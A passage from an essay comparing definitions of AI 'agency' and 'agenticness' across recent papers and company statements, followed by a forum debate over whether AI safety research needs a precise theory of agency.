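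The drawback is that the parts may be hard to separate. A good planner may have to decide what to find out next, which already involves pursuing a goal. Harmless parts can also form a risky whole. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues argue in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) that a group of simple AI agents can have abilities that none of them has alone, because of how they interact with one another, with people and with their surroundings. A company that inspected only the planner might miss what the planner does once someone connects it to a bank account.

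Others would keep the word "agent" but use it more strictly. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) requires an agent to have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step plans, and keep track of its situation across interactions. Basic chatbots don't meet these minimum requirements. For what they call *functional agency*, Miehling and colleagues require a system to act towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They say that functional agency concerns a system's freedom to choose means, not ends. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* prefers a definition closer to the philosophical one, on which an agent is something that things can be "up to".

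Each of these definitions would make arguments clearer if everyone used it, but they differ on which systems have agency. Miehling and colleagues give an ordinary language model some functional agency because it adapts to the conversation, whereas Bent would exclude it if it keeps no memory between conversations. Companies also have their own definitions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that OpenAI emphasises completing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasises language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. A stricter definition can't fix a weak argument. Restricting "agent" to systems with long-term plans and large aims makes it easier to argue that agents seek power, but harder to show that capable AI systems will be agents.

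The most drastic fix is to drop the word "agency". Bent avoids it because of its philosophical and sociological associations and measures "agenticness" instead. But the word is hard to avoid entirely. Lassiter and Bent also adopt "agenticness", yet they describe their collection of tests as covering the capabilities that make up "AI agency". A plain description, such as "this program can spend £500 without asking anyone", avoids the problem more reliably, but it is narrow, and comparing that program with a warehouse robot or a trade union would still require a general term.

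### Whether anyone needs a precise definition

AI safety researchers who work on the theory of agents often say that "we are confused about agency". The forum post *We are confused about agency* questions this claim. It compares agency to biological life, whose many forms share some principles and limits, though there may be no single neat theory of them. It recommends working on narrower problems that matter for safety, such as what it would mean for an AI system to reliably let people correct it.

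One critic replied that physicists before Einstein could have said the same about space and time, because they had many accurate equations but had not yet found a better theory. The post's author answered that making AI safe is more like landing on the moon, where engineers overcome particular obstacles. Another reader thought the field had barely reached the stage of the first rocket equation. A third pointed out that biologists before Darwin knew a great deal about living things, and that this knowledge would have been a poor reason to think they had the right concepts.

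The author seems right that much useful work can be done without a general theory. Researchers can find out whether a model accepts correction, and a reader can check the argument about Martha, without knowing what all agents have in common. But a rough idea can stop being good enough when technology separates things that used to go together. Doctors rarely needed a precise definition of death until ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working. People who plan well have usually also had a will of their own and been answerable for what they did, so one word could cover all three. An AI system may plan well without having a will of its own or being answerable for what it does, so anyone writing rules for it has to say which of the three the rules are about.
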